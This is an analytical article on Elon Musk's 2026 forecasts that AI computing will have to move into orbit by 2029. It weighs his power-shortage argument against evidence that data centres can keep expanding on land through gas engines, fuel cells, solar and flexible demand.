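# Elon Musk's forecast that AI computing will have to move into orbit by 2029

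## What Musk predicted about 2029

An orbital data centre is a satellite, or a group of linked satellites, that carries chips for artificial intelligence (AI), runs them on sunlight and sends the results to Earth by radio or laser. So far only small experiments have flown, but companies are planning much larger systems. *Musk predicts more AI capacity will be in orbit than on earth* (Ma, 2026) reports that SpaceX, the rocket company that Elon Musk runs, launched a test satellite with an AI server from the startup Starcloud in November 2025. Google put the first test craft of its Project Suncatcher into orbit in October 2026. Jeff Bezos's rocket company Blue Origin has proposed up to 51,600 data-centre satellites, and SpaceX asked US regulators in January 2026 for permission to launch up to one million for its planned constellation, Starmind.

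On 14 August 2026 Musk predicted in a post on the social network X that orbital compute would be "the only way to scale AI probably sometime in 2029". He gave two reasons, "power availability & permitting problems on land". Benzinga's *Elon Musk Says AI Could Hit Earth's Power Wall in 2029* (2026) reproduced the post. Compute is the processing capacity that companies use to train and run AI models, and orbital compute would place that capacity on satellites. Scaling AI means continuing to add compute.

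Musk was writing as the head of a company that builds AI computing capacity on land and plans to build it in orbit. In February 2026 SpaceX acquired xAI, Musk's AI company and the maker of the chatbot Grok. The Decoder describes the deal as mostly stock, with SpaceX valued at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion. The deal included X, which xAI already owned. SpaceX went public in June in what was then a record stock-market listing. *SpaceX could hit $1tn a year by 2030, Musk claims* (Stan, 2026) reported that within days Musk was projecting revenue far above the estimates of Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley.

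### What a gigawatt of compute is

People in the industry usually measure a data centre's size by the electric power it draws, because watts stay comparable as chips change from year to year. A gigawatt is one billion watts. The United States uses about 500 gigawatts of electricity on average, so a one-gigawatt data centre running at full power would use about 0.2% of the country's electricity and need about half the generating capacity of the Hoover Dam.

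In *Elon Musk*, the transcript of a 5 February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Musk estimated that 110,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips need about 300 megawatts of generating capacity, and 330,000 need roughly a gigawatt. That is around three kilowatts per chip, much more than the chip itself consumes, because the total also covers everything else in the building and the power supply behind it.

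A data centre gets its electricity from the public grid or from on-site power, which usually means gas turbines next to the data centre. Transformers lower the voltage to a level the equipment can use. Ordinary processors and storage feed data to the AI chips, and networking gear connects thousands of chips so that they can work on one job. Nearly all the power becomes heat, so the site needs enough cooling for the hottest hour of the year. In Memphis, where xAI built its Colossus data centres, Musk put the extra power for peak cooling at 40%. He added another 20 to 25% so that generators could go offline for servicing. Multiplied together, these allowances require a power plant about 1.7 times as large as the computing equipment alone would need.

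A forecast in gigawatts is hard to check without knowing what the figure includes. One company may count the chips and their supporting equipment, while another counts the power plant and its reserve, so the same building can have two quite different figures. Here, a gigawatt of compute means AI chips and supporting equipment that together draw one gigawatt. By the rough count Patel used in the interview, the world had 20 to 25 gigawatts in early 2026. SpaceX has since reported 1.4 gigawatts of its own, all on land.

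Companies use this capacity for training, which builds a model, and inference, which runs the finished model to answer requests. When Patel asked which the orbital machines would do, Musk answered that most AI would be inference.

### What changes in orbit

A satellite gets its power from solar panels instead of a grid connection or turbines. Above the atmosphere, sunlight arrives at about 1,361 watts per square metre whatever the weather. In a suitable sun-synchronous orbit, which keeps a fixed angle to the Sun, a satellite is in daylight almost all the time. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* identifies this steady, intense sunlight, and the cheap energy it could provide, as the main argument for putting data centres in orbit.

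A satellite also has to get rid of all the heat its computers generate, as former NASA official Rebekah Reed pointed out to Michigan Public (2026). Space is cold, but it is a vacuum, with no air or water to carry heat away, so the satellite can only radiate it as infrared light from large panels called radiators. These and the panels that supply power make the satellites big. A slide from one of Musk's presentations shows a design called "AI Sat Mini" that is larger than Starship, the rocket meant to launch it.

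Starship is SpaceX's largest rocket, and the company intends to recover and refly all of it. The Starmind plan depends on SpaceX doing this often and cheaply. SpaceX announced AI1, its first design for a Starmind satellite, in June 2026.

### The forecasts in order

Musk has made several predictions about AI in orbit, and people often conflate them. The first were about cost. At a US-Saudi investment forum in November 2025, he suggested that solar-powered satellites would be the cheapest way to run AI within four or five years, 3DTested reported. On 2 February 2026, when he announced the merger with xAI, he shortened that estimate to "2 to 3 years" in a statement that Fortune (2026) quoted. Three days later he told Patel that space would be the cheapest place to put AI in "36 months or less", and probably closer to 30. Thirty to 36 months from that interview is August 2028 to February 2029.

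The merger announcement also contained an early version of the August post. "In the long term," Musk wrote, "space-based AI is obviously the only way to scale." In the interview he told his hosts more bluntly that they would not be able to scale on the ground at all. He attached no year to either remark, and some of his argument concerned amounts of power that nobody expects to need this decade, such as a millionth of the Sun's output. On 14 August he added a date, 2029, and the obstacles he described were now the everyday ones of finding electricity and getting permission to build.

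Musk does not seem to have called 2029 the most important year for AI, although that claim has become associated with his August post. It comes from the headline of a Russian news item, Jin (2026), *Маск назвал 2029 год важнейшим для ИИ*, which appeared on the technology site iXBT the morning after the post. The phrase is not in the post, and below the headline the article attributes to Musk only the prediction about orbital computing and his two reasons for it. No other statement by Musk in those terms has come to light. The phrase is probably the headline writer's interpretation of his prediction.

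Later in August, Musk wrote in a post that SpaceX and Nvidia had designed a version of Nvidia's Vera Rubin computing system for use in space. He said the first launch would come in the fourth quarter of 2027, "with significant scale in 2028". OODA Loop's *SpaceX orbital data center launch moved up to 2027, Musk says* quoted the post.

Only Chinese reports of Musk's 31 October post were available, and they differ slightly. *全球首富马斯克预言：2029 年太空 AI 算力将远超地面算力* (2026), from the technology site IT Home (IT之家), says Musk predicted that by 2028 more computing capacity will be added each month in orbit than on land, and that by 2029 far more will be. *马斯克：预计2028年底太空AI算力新增规模将超过地面* (2026), from the business news outlet Jiemian (界面), is more cautious, saying that additions in orbit "may" overtake those on land by the end of 2028, with the gap widening in 2029. Jiemian also reported a forecast by Shaun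 Maguire, a partner at the investment firm Sequoia, that SpaceX's revenue would rise from $51.5 billion in 2026 to $731 billion in 2028.

IT Home's headline, that AI computing in space will far exceed computing on the ground in 2029, is easily misread as meaning that most of the world's AI will be in orbit by then. Orbit could add more capacity than land each month and still have less in total. In an invented example, land starts 2029 with 60 gigawatts and gains 2 a month, while orbit starts with none and gains 4 a month. At the end of the year, orbit has 48 gigawatts and land has 84. At those rates, orbit would not catch up until the middle of 2031.

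Musk had also made a volume forecast in February. He told Patel that within five years, by early 2031, SpaceX would launch more AI into space every year than the cumulative total on Earth, which he took to mean a few hundred gigawatts a year. That forecast was bolder than the October post in one respect, since it compared a single year's launches with everything ever installed on land, but the October post set a much nearer date.

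### Cost, necessity and volume

In February Musk predicted that orbit would be the cheapest place for AI, in August that it would be the only place left to expand, and in October that more new capacity would be added in orbit than on the ground. These are separate predictions, since any one of them could turn out true with the other two false.

Orbital computing could become cheaper than computing on land but remain a small business for years, because SpaceX could not build or launch satellites fast enough. Developers on land would keep building at somewhat higher prices and would still add most of the world's new capacity. If power and permits ran out on land in 2029 while satellites were still expensive and few, Musk would be right that orbit was the only way to scale, but very little scaling would happen. Alternatively, orbit might overtake land in monthly additions while costing more,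 because buyers would pay extra to have their chips running a year sooner, and capacity on land could still keep growing.

If growth on land stopped completely, any new capacity in orbit, even a single satellite a month, would exceed what was added on land. The volume forecast for 2029 could therefore come true because growth on land had collapsed, even if little capacity were added in orbit. Musk presumably does not have this in mind.

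Success is easiest to define for cost, at least on paper. Musk's claim can be checked by comparing the full cost of delivering a given amount of AI output from orbit (chips, satellite, launch, ground links, replacement of failed hardware) with the full cost of the same output from a new data centre on land. For Musk to be right, the orbital cost has to be lower by February 2029, and strictly much lower, since he said "by far the cheapest". A low price from SpaceX would not prove this, because a company can sell below cost to win customers. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, estimates that orbital compute with today's technology costs several times more than compute on land.

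The August forecast is harder to interpret because so much depends on the word "only". Read literally, it comes true if, at some point in 2029, developers on land have chips to install and customers waiting but can add almost no capacity because of limits on electricity and permits. A slowdown would not count, nor would a halt caused by a lack of chips or money. On this reading, one large data centre opening on schedule late in 2029, with more to follow, would be evidence against the forecast, and a dozen would refute it. In February Musk made an exception for China, where electricity output is rising fast. The August post contains no such exception, so continued building in China would be enough to falsify it as a statement about the world.

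Some readers have taken Musk to mean something milder. Benzinga interpreted him as saying that data centres on Earth would keep working, but that finding power for the next gigawatt might eventually become harder than building it. It cites the investment bank JPMorgan, which expects SpaceX to reach roughly 9 gigawatts on land by 2029 and to turn to orbit for additional capacity after that. JPMorgan's forecast is about one company's choices, so it could be correct even if Google, Microsoft and everyone else kept building on land. In that case, it would not support the claim that orbit is the only way. Musk should be held to the literal reading because it is what he wrote, but the milder one is a more plausible prediction and should be judged separately.

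The forecast about volume requires more AI capacity to start operating in orbit than on land in some month no later than December 2028, and far more through 2029. Neither Chinese report limits the comparison to SpaceX, so the total for land should include all companies in all countries. Satellites should count once they are operating, which was Musk's standard in February, and a gigawatt should be defined the same way in orbit and on land.

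On SpaceX's earnings call of 20 October, eleven days before the volume forecast, Musk said that the company could add about 10 gigawatts of AI capacity on land in 2027, as EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX Could Add About 10 Gigawatts of Ground AI Capacity* (2026) reported. That is more than 800 megawatts a month, or some 275,000 GB300 chips by his own conversion. For orbit to outpace land, the capacity added there each month would have to exceed that figure plus whatever every other company adds on the ground. If the first Vera Rubin system flies in the last quarter of 2027, as planned, SpaceX will have between 12 and 15 months to get from one satellite to that rate.

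## Musk's case for moving AI computing into orbit

Patel opened the February interview by objecting that energy accounts for only 10 to 15% of the cost of owning a data centre, that most of the money goes on chips, and that chips in orbit are hard or impossible to repair. Musk did not dispute the percentages, but answered that the difficulty was getting the energy at all. He argued that chip output is growing more or less exponentially while electricity output outside China is almost flat, so at some point there will not be enough electricity to run the chips.

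Patel's percentages show why Musk needs this answer. If moving to orbit cut the cost of energy by 90% and changed nothing else, the total cost would fall by 9 to 13.5%, and SpaceX would have to pay for the rocket and the satellite out of that saving. Cheap sunlight alone therefore cannot make orbit "by far the cheapest" place for AI. A shortage of power on land might, because companies with chips they cannot power would pay a great deal for somewhere to run them.

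### Why Musk expects power to run short

Patel and his co-host John Collison, president of the payments company Stripe, pressed Musk on each way of getting more electricity. Connecting to the grid is slow, Musk said, because a utility takes a year just to study a large request. A company can build its own power plant instead, as xAI did, but he said manufacturers had sold out of gas turbines through 2030. He traced that backlog to the turbines' blades and vanes, which only three companies in the world cast. A buyer can get every other part 12 to 18 months sooner.

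He also described the difficulty xAI had in bringing a gigawatt online. The company linked many turbines together, had trouble with permits in Tennessee, built the power plant across the state border in Mississippi and ran high-voltage lines several miles back to the data centre.

His hosts' main alternative was solar power on land. Patel calculated that panels producing an average of one terawatt (1,000 gigawatts), about twice current US electricity use, would cover roughly 1% of the country's land. Musk replied that nobody would get the permits, and that US tariffs of several hundred percent kept out imported panels. When Collison suggested private land in Texas or Nevada for the next few data centres, Musk agreed that solar on Earth was "a good way to go", but said that finding land, getting permits and adding batteries all take time, and that factories can increase their output of solar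 cells only so fast. SpaceX and Tesla each aim to make 100 gigawatts of cells a year.

Musk supported his argument with growth rates on 1 September, when he spoke by video to a meeting of G20 ministers in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, an event covered in ABC11's *G20 Innovation Ministerial talks spotlight AI, data centers* (2026). According to IANS's *Musk warns G20 of looming AI power crunch* (2026), he said that production of AI chips was rising by 40 to 50% a year and available power outside China by only 10 to 20%. He also cited analysts who expected AI chips to be at least 15 gigawatts short of power in 2027. Later that day he shared Grok's summary of the speech, which gave the same figures and is reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Musk warns G20 of a 15 gigawatt AI power shortfall by 2027* (2026).

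Growth of 10 to 20% far exceeds the "more or less flat" output he described in February. He was probably referring to all electricity generation in the interview, but only to the part AI companies can get at the G20. Leaving out China makes sense for his purpose because, as InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект і робототехніка* (2026) reports, he pointed out that export controls keep the newest chips out of China, so its abundant electricity cannot run them. *머스크·저커버그, G20에 "AI 규제 풀고 데이터센터 늘려야"* (정, 2026) reports that he also warned that a power shortage elsewhere could give China the lead in AI.

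Musk offered the ministers a remedy on land. He told them that countries that wanted AI data centres should "construct a lot of power and offer that to AI companies", and that they would collect taxes and fees in return. Less than three weeks earlier, he had written that orbit would probably be the only way to scale.

### The growth race in numbers

Musk summed up the problem at the G20 by saying that the faster-rising quantity must eventually overwhelm the slower one. To estimate how soon, suppose that in 2026 the world outside China adds exactly enough power for the AI chips it makes, and call that amount 1. After that, the power needed by each year's new chips grows by 45% a year and the new power available to them grows by 15%, the midpoints of Musk's ranges.

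| Year | Power needed by that year's new chips | New power available | Share of new chips without power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 2027 | 1.45 | 1.15 | 21% |
| 2028 | 2.10 | 1.32 | 37% |
| 2029 | 3.05 | 1.52 | 50% |

Chips made in 2029 need about 3.0 times as much power as those made in 2026, but the power available for them is only about 1.5 times the 2026 amount, so half of them cannot be switched on. The chips left over from 2027 and 2028 also lack power. Without more power, about a third of all the chips made from 2026 through 2029 are idle at the end of 2029.

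The ratio of chips to power grows about 26% a year, so it doubles in three years. The size of the shortage depends heavily on which growth rates are chosen from Musk's ranges. In 2029, 37% of the chips made would have no power if chip output grew 40% a year and power 20%, and 61% would have none if the rates were 50% and 10%. Even if developers added 50% more power in 2026 than they needed that year, and did not save the surplus, the shortage would still arrive in 2028.

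Musk's figure of 15 gigawatts is hard to reconcile with the assumption that power supply matched demand in 2026. The table's shortfall for 2027 is 0.30 times the power needed by the chips made in 2026, so a shortfall of 15 gigawatts would mean those chips needed 50 gigawatts. By Patel's rough count, that is more than twice the capacity of all the AI chips in the world at the start of the year. The analysts must have assumed that power was already short in 2026, used different growth rates, or counted power differently.

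The result depends most on the assumption that chip output and power supply keep growing at their current rates while the gap between them widens. But idle chips waste money, so their owners have a strong reason to pay more for power. If energy is 10 to 15% of the cost of a data centre, a developer could pay double for it and total costs would rise by only 10 to 15%. Developers could therefore buy more expensive turbines, batteries or fuel cells. Buyers who still could not find power would stop ordering chips, and chip output would grow more slowly. So even if Musk is right about today's rates, half the world's new chips are unlikely to end up sitting in warehouses, and higher prices and slower growth are more plausible.

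The AI commentator thezvi objected in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* that flat electricity output is a policy choice, which a country can reverse. In his advice to the G20, Musk also assumed that governments can increase output.

Chip output may also grow more slowly than the example above assumes, because AI chips need memory to run. On SpaceX's earnings call of 4 August, Musk said that memory was the limiting factor at that moment and that its output was growing by about 20% a year (SpaceX, 2026). If the memory supply held AI chip output to the same growth rate, about 12% of the chips made in 2029 would lack power in that example, instead of 50%. Memory makers can divert supply from phones and laptops to AI, so AI chip output can grow faster than total memory output for a while, but not indefinitely.

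In February Musk expected chips to start piling up without power towards the end of 2026, but in September he pushed the serious shortfall back to 2027. For his own company, he was deliberately planning more power than its chips would need, because power equipment costs little compared with chips. On the August call he said that SpaceX was lining up projects with a combined 20 gigawatts of power and cooling for the end of 2027, and that about 15 gigawatts would probably be ready on time. He expected the company's chips to need closer to 10 gigawatts than 5 by then.

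In October SpaceX raised its computing target to 13 gigawatts or more, according to the investment newsletter *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). 金融界's *SpaceX(SPCX.US)Q3电话会* (2026) reported that the company expected its capital spending to rise to between $35 billion and $40 billion in the fourth quarter, about twice the second-quarter figure. Musk would say that SpaceX is unusually good at building hardware and that others will struggle to copy it. That is a fair reply, but it means the coming shortage depends on skill and speed as well as on how much power is available on land.

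### Why solar panels yield more in orbit

The next step in Musk's argument is that orbit has plenty of power if land runs short. He told Patel that a solar panel produces about five times as much in space as on the ground. The figure is easy to reconstruct. Manufacturers rate panels under light of 1,000 watts per square metre, roughly what reaches the ground at noon on a clear day, so a panel rated at one kilowatt produces that much only around midday in good weather. Night, cloud, winter and the low sun of morning and evening reduce its average over the year to 250 watts, if it produces 25% of its rated output, the figure Patel used for land.

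In an orbit with constant daylight, the same panel receives the full 1,361 watts per square metre. Before losses from heat and radiation damage, it would average about 1,360 watts, or 5.4 times its average on the ground. Most of the advantage comes from continuous daylight, which multiplies output by four, and the lack of atmosphere adds about a third. The ratio is about 4.5 compared with a very sunny desert site, where a panel might average 30% of its rating, and about 9 compared with a cloudy northern site, where it might average 15%.

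Musk's figure rose from five to ten within one interview answer because he switched from energy to cost. A data centre runs all night, so a solar plant on land needs batteries to power it after dark. He estimated that doing without them roughly doubled the saving and made solar power in orbit ten times cheaper. This implies that batteries cost about as much as the panels they serve. He added that solar cells for space are cheaper to make because they need little glass and no heavy frame to withstand the weather. The tenfold figure covers only the generating equipment and excludes the price of getting it into orbit. Musk said the advantage appears once "your cost of access to space becomes low".

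The fivefold figure also strengthens Musk's case apart from cost, because if solar cells are scarce, the limited supply would produce more power in orbit. The 100 gigawatts of cells that SpaceX hopes to make each year would supply an average of about 25 gigawatts on land at Patel's rate, and more than 130 in constant sunlight in orbit.

Not all of the planned satellites would have constant sunlight. In March 2026 SpaceX gave the US regulator a representative layout for its constellation, with 998,240 satellites in four groups. About half would fly in near-polar, sun-synchronous orbits. The other half would orbit at about 30 degrees to the equator, at altitudes between roughly 690 and 980 kilometres. At that angle and height, a satellite passes through Earth's shadow on every orbit and can spend up to about a third of its time in the dark. Its panels would then produce closer to 3.6 times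 as much power as on land, and it would need batteries to keep computing in the shadow. Musk told Patel that a high enough orbit avoids the shadow, but these orbits are too low.

### Permits, rockets and mass production

Panels on land also need a site, which in Musk's experience causes much of the delay. A satellite needs no land and has no residents nearby. When Patel suggested that going to space was really a way round regulation, Musk replied that scaling is harder on the ground than in space.

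SpaceX made the claim more formally to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellites in the United States, after Amazon, Blue Origin, the satellite operator Viasat, astronomers and others objected to its plan for a million satellites. SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), dated 16 March, said the company could add computing in orbit at a scale and speed that building on land could not match. It said that orbital computing would cut emissions, disturb less land and avoid some of the environmental harm of expanding the grid. In response to concerns about crowded orbits, SpaceX said its satellites would take up 0.005% of the space between 500 and 2,000 kilometres up, and pointed to the more than 10,000 satellites it already operates. It also argued that the federal law requiring environmental reviews does not apply to satellites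 in space.

A single federal licence could cover all one million satellites, although the constellation would affect others, as the objections show. A company building the same capacity on land would have to find dozens of sites and win approval at each one.

Musk's plan depends on Starship flying often. In his calculation for Patel, he assumed 100 kilowatts of computing per ton launched, so launching a million tons a year would put 100 gigawatts into orbit annually. Patel estimated that this would take about 10,000 Starship flights a year, or more than one an hour. Musk agreed and said that 20 or 30 ships might be enough if each could fly again after about 30 hours. At that pace, 30 ships would make about 8,800 flights a year, somewhat fewer than Patel's estimate.

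On the August call, Musk said that SpaceX's Falcon rockets lift about 2,500 tons a year and the rest of the world about 300, so the goal of a million tons a year would be 400 times SpaceX's present rate. He expected Starship eventually to reach 10 million tons a year. The chief financial officer, Bret Johnsen, said that Starship was meant to carry four times as much as Falcon 9 and cut launch costs by a factor of ten.

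Musk also predicted on the call that Starship would probably be flying at least once a day by August 2027. Daily flights of 100 tons each would carry about 3.7 gigawatts of computing in a year if they carried nothing else. That is well under half of the 10 gigawatts that SpaceX hopes to add on land in 2027.

SpaceX also plans to mass-produce the satellites that Starship would carry, as it already does for Starlink, its satellite internet service. On the August call Musk said he expected the space version of Nvidia's Vera Rubin system, which joins 72 chips into one computer, to be simpler and cheaper than the standard rack. He said SpaceX would therefore install it on the ground too, which means any saving on the computer would help data centres on land as much as those in orbit. Musk told Patel that most faulty chips fail early, so SpaceX could run them on the ground first, discard the failures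 and launch the rest without expecting to repair them.

Musk told investors in August that data centres on the ground were "a trivial problem" compared with large reusable rockets. This is consistent with his February position only if the difficulty on land lies in power and permits rather than engineering. He proposes to avoid slow approvals on land by solving a very hard engineering problem in orbit, where the solution can then be repeated thousands of times.

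### From 100 gigawatts to the Moon

Musk's first large goal for the plan was 100 gigawatts a year, and in February he wanted the solar power and the chips for it by 2030. At one kilowatt per chip, that means 100 million chips a year. He did not think existing manufacturers could supply them, because a new chip factory takes about five years to reach full production. He planned to build his own factory, called Terafab, to make processors and memory and package them together. He admitted the attempt might fail. Cape Fear Advisors reported that by October the company was talking about producing Terafab chips in volume in 2028.

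This goal is hard to reconcile with the growth race. Musk told Patel that power is the limit until companies can reach orbit cheaply, and that chips are the limit afterwards. He expected the shortage to be of chips in three to four years, and three years from the interview is early 2029. So if Starship works as he hopes, the main obstacle to expanding AI in 2029 will be making enough chips, and companies would soon send any surplus of unpowered chips into orbit.

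Musk thought rocket fuel would become hard to supply at about a terawatt a year, which is more than the few hundred gigawatts a year he forecast for early 2031. To go further, he would build factories on the Moon. Lunar soil is about 20% silicon, he said, and also contains aluminium, so the factories could make solar cells and radiators, while the chips, which are light and valuable, came from Earth. A mass driver, an electromagnetic track that flings cargo into space without a rocket, would launch the finished satellites. He thought this could reach a petawatt, or 1,000 terawatts, a year. He acknowledged that the idea sounded "totally nuts" when he raised it again on the August call.

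Musk takes these goals from the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by how much energy they use. He told Patel that Earth receives about half a billionth of the Sun's output, so anyone who wants even a millionth must leave the planet. That is true, although he put a millionth of the Sun's output at roughly 100,000 times the world's electricity, and the correct figure is around 100 million times. A terawatt of solar power, however, would fit on 1% of the United States by Patel's estimate, and all the world's AI computing in early 2026 came to about a fortieth of a terawatt. The planet's limits are a reason to go to space eventually, but Musk's argument for 2029 depends entirely on how fast people can build power plants.

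## The case that AI can keep growing on land

Musk's date of 2029 assumes that by then builders on land will be unable to get much more power at any price. Many people who study AI's electricity supply agree that power is scarce, and that the scarcity delays data centres and makes them more expensive, but they expect AI companies to keep overcoming it by spending more. Four researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI, made a similar argument in a December 2025 essay, *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* Epoch AI's *AI energy use* sums up the essay's thesis by calling power "less of a bottleneck than you think".

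Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, attributes the flat US electricity output that worries Musk to demand that has also been flat for decades. The price of electricity after inflation has stayed roughly level since the early 2000s, and it would probably have risen if producers had been struggling to keep up. Ostrovsky thinks supply will "probably" grow now that customers want more, though utilities could still fall behind and cause shortages.

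Utilities have not expanded for a generation and may be out of practice. *The Rise of AI*, from the National Center for Energy Analytics, describes the expected growth as faster and larger than any in the history of utilities, and warns of strained supply chains and too few workers. It still concludes that the United States can produce the gas, pipelines and engines it needs, and that gas will dominate for the next two to five years. It expects new nuclear plants and long transmission lines in five to ten years, which is mostly too late to help by 2029.

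### What AI companies can afford to pay

The central argument is that a data centre can quickly earn back the cost of its own power plant. In the SemiAnalysis report *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) estimate that a plant for a one-gigawatt data centre with no grid connection costs about $5 billion. They estimate that a gigawatt of compute can bring in $100 billion a year from inference, with a gross margin above 90%. That is roughly $250 million of gross profit a day, so the plant would pay for itself in 20 days, or 40 if it cost twice as much.

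Waiting costs far more, because at that rate a gigawatt of chips that sits idle for a month loses more than $8 billion in revenue, enough to pay for the whole power plant. A developer should therefore choose a plant that costs twice as much, or burns fuel much less efficiently, if it is ready even a few weeks sooner.

The $100 billion figure applies to leading AI companies selling access to their models at today's prices. Chips used for training earn nothing directly, and competition could push prices down. But even if a gigawatt earned a tenth as much, the power plant would cost only half a year's revenue, and the developer would have more reason to worry about paying for the chips than for the plant. An older estimate in Asterisk's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?* put the chips for a one-gigawatt centre at about $20 billion and a gas plant to run it at $3.5 billion.

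AI companies have also made on-site power cheaper by accepting more interruptions. Data centres traditionally aimed for "five nines", meaning they ran 99.999% of the time and were down for about five minutes a year. A stand-alone power plant needs many spare generators to achieve that. According to *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026), many of the AI data centres Meta builds for itself have no backup generators and aim for only two nines, or 99%, which allows about 88 hours of downtime a year.

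### Gas turbines and engines

Most of the new on-site power comes from natural gas. The industry calls on-site power "behind-the-meter" because it does not pass through the meter connecting a site to the public grid. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect it to supply well over half of new US data centres from 2028, and they expect the potential market for the equipment to exceed 50 gigawatts a year by 2029.

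A gas turbine burns fuel in compressed air and forces the hot gas through rows of blades, which turn a generator. The largest models produce about 400 megawatts each. Smaller ones, adapted from jet engines, produce 30 to 115 megawatts and can change their output within minutes. They can also be quick to install. Ostrovsky points out that xAI used gas turbines to bring a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days.

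Musk was right that turbine makers are sold out for years. Holbrook and colleagues put the first free production slots beyond 2030. But many buyers have switched to piston engines, which resemble very large truck engines and produce between 0.5 and 20 megawatts each. They don't need the large cast blades that Musk identified as the bottleneck. Utilities rarely want these engines, so data centres face less competition for them. SemiAnalysis counted 22 manufacturers with large off-grid orders from data centres by September 2026, up from 12 a year earlier. Caterpillar is raising its output of large engines to nearly three times the 2024 level, and the Austrian company INNIO expects its yearly capacity to grow from 3.5 gigawatts in 2025 to about 10 by 2030.

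OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, Texas, will run 1.4 gigawatts of computing equipment without a grid connection. Its more than 500 engines, of 4.25 megawatts each, can produce at least 2.1 gigawatts, about 1.5 times what the computers need. The extra capacity is for cooling and for covering engines under repair.

Holbrook and colleagues counted binding orders for 75 gigawatts of on-site equipment to power AI. Buyers placed about 20 gigawatts of those orders in the second quarter of 2026. If the ratio of equipment to compute at OpenAI's campus is typical, the 75 gigawatts could run about 50 gigawatts of compute. Epoch AI estimated that the world had about 30 gigawatts of compute at the end of 2025. But most of the orders are a long way from becoming power plants, and only about 3 gigawatts of US data-centre capacity will be running on such plants by the end of 2026.

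Gas has to reach the site, and pipelines can take longer to put in place than engines. A 13-mile line in Louisiana, which will feed the utility plants that will power Meta's Hyperion campus, needs 19 months from federal application to first delivery. Texas lets developers build lines within the state with much less federal involvement, which is one reason so many choose it. Engines also need electricians and mechanics, whom the data centre is trying to hire too.

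AI chips also draw power unevenly. At Colossus 1, xAI's first Memphis data centre, demand jumped by 10 to 20 megawatts several times a second, which wears out the shafts of turbines and generators. xAI installed 150 megawatts of Tesla batteries to absorb the swings. This worked well enough to become common, but it adds another large piece of equipment to every order.

Many developers treat on-site gas generators as temporary power until the grid connection arrives. The generators can then become backups or move to another site, so one set could power several data centres in turn while they wait for the grid.

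### Fuel cells

A fuel cell generates electricity from natural gas through a chemical reaction, without burning it. It still emits carbon dioxide, but far less of the smog-forming nitrogen oxides that bring a gas plant under stricter air-quality rules. Holbrook and colleagues describe a proposed 560-megawatt fuel-cell plant in Texas that received its air permit 26 days after the state received the application. That step can take a year or more for turbines, though the permit doesn't show that the project had a customer or a gas supply.

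Fuel cells also don't require the boilermakers and specialised welders who build large gas plants. But almost all orders go to one company, Bloom Energy, and nobody has yet run fuel cells at this scale. They also respond slowly to sudden changes in demand, so they need supercapacitors, which store a small amount of electricity and release it very quickly. SemiAnalysis estimates that Project Jupiter, a campus Oracle plans in New Mexico with 2.45 gigawatts of fuel cells, would need about 1.6 gigawatts of supercapacitors. The largest existing installation has 58 megawatts.

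### Solar power with batteries

Solar panels need no pipeline or air permit, and their fuel is free, but they can't power a data centre at night without storage. At the 25% average output that Patel assumed in his interview with Musk, a steady gigawatt requires about 4 gigawatts of panels before losses, which by his estimate of land use would cover roughly 90 square kilometres. The site would also need 14 gigawatt-hours of batteries to run through 14 hours without useful sun. *Elon Is Doing It Again* (Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2026) reports that SpaceX is installing 5.9 gigawatt-hours at Colossus 2, which could soon be the world's largest battery installation. It would supply a gigawatt for about six hours.

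Connecting solar to the grid avoids some of this, but solar plants in the same region all produce power at about the same time, so each new one helps less on a winter morning or after sunset. Batteries that last four hours help with four-hour shortages, but once a grid has enough of them, adding more helps little. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect the United States to add more than 20 gigawatts each of solar and batteries a year, but count only a small part of that as firm power, which a grid can rely on when supplies are tight.

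A site with no grid connection also has to protect itself from short circuits. Breakers trip when a fault causes a surge of current, and engines or turbines supply five to ten times their normal current during a fault. Solar panels and batteries connect through electronics that limit the surge to about twice normal at most, so ordinary breakers may not trip. The developer Crusoe is still trying to run an off-grid data centre on solar power and batteries, with the battery company Redwood. Live Science's *Computing power is no longer the AI bottleneck* reports that Google is building large solar and storage projects alongside data centres in Texas through Intersect, an energy developer it acquired. Holbrook and colleagues note, however, that Google's large renewable-powered sites stay connected to the grid.

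Solar is therefore more useful before 2029 for reducing gas use than for replacing gas. Gas engines on site can supply power at night and during weeks with little sun, so a developer can install panels and batteries as they become available.

### Using less power at peak hours

The grid also has spare capacity for most of the year, because utilities build enough plants to meet demand in the few hottest or coldest hours. A data centre that cut its use in those hours could connect without requiring a new plant. Ostrovsky reports that the grid could free 76 gigawatts if data centres partly shut down at peak times, reducing their annual consumption by 0.25%. That cut equals about 22 hours a year at zero power, or 44 at half power.

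The 76-gigawatt estimate doesn't contradict SemiAnalysis's view that the US grid will have no spare capacity by 2027. SemiAnalysis estimates how much new demand the grid can serve at the worst hour of the year, whereas the 76 gigawatts would serve customers who agree to cut their power use during that hour.

AI companies seem well suited to this, since some already tolerate 88 hours of downtime. They could also move work elsewhere. According to eWeek's *AI Data Center Power Demand Is Testing the Grid*, the US energy secretary's advisory board suggested sending some inference requests to regions with spare power, but warned that the country would still need new firm power. Hyperdimensional's *Out of Thin Air* argues that flexible demand is especially valuable now because turbines, transformers and transmission lines will probably stay scarce for several years.

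So far the rules do little to encourage data centres to use less power when supply is short. CSIS's *Power Access for AI* points out that electricity markets can pay power plants to produce less when there is too much supply, but have no equivalent way to get large customers to use less when there is too little. Regulators often assume that a data centre will draw its maximum when the grid is most strained, and then require upgrades to match. Idle chips are also expensive, for the same reason that developers will pay so much for power. Ostrovsky remarks that data centres would already be cutting their use if it were easy. Still, this flexibility is the one source of power on land that needs few new power plants, and a regulator could make it available much sooner than a developer could get a turbine.

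### Building where power is available

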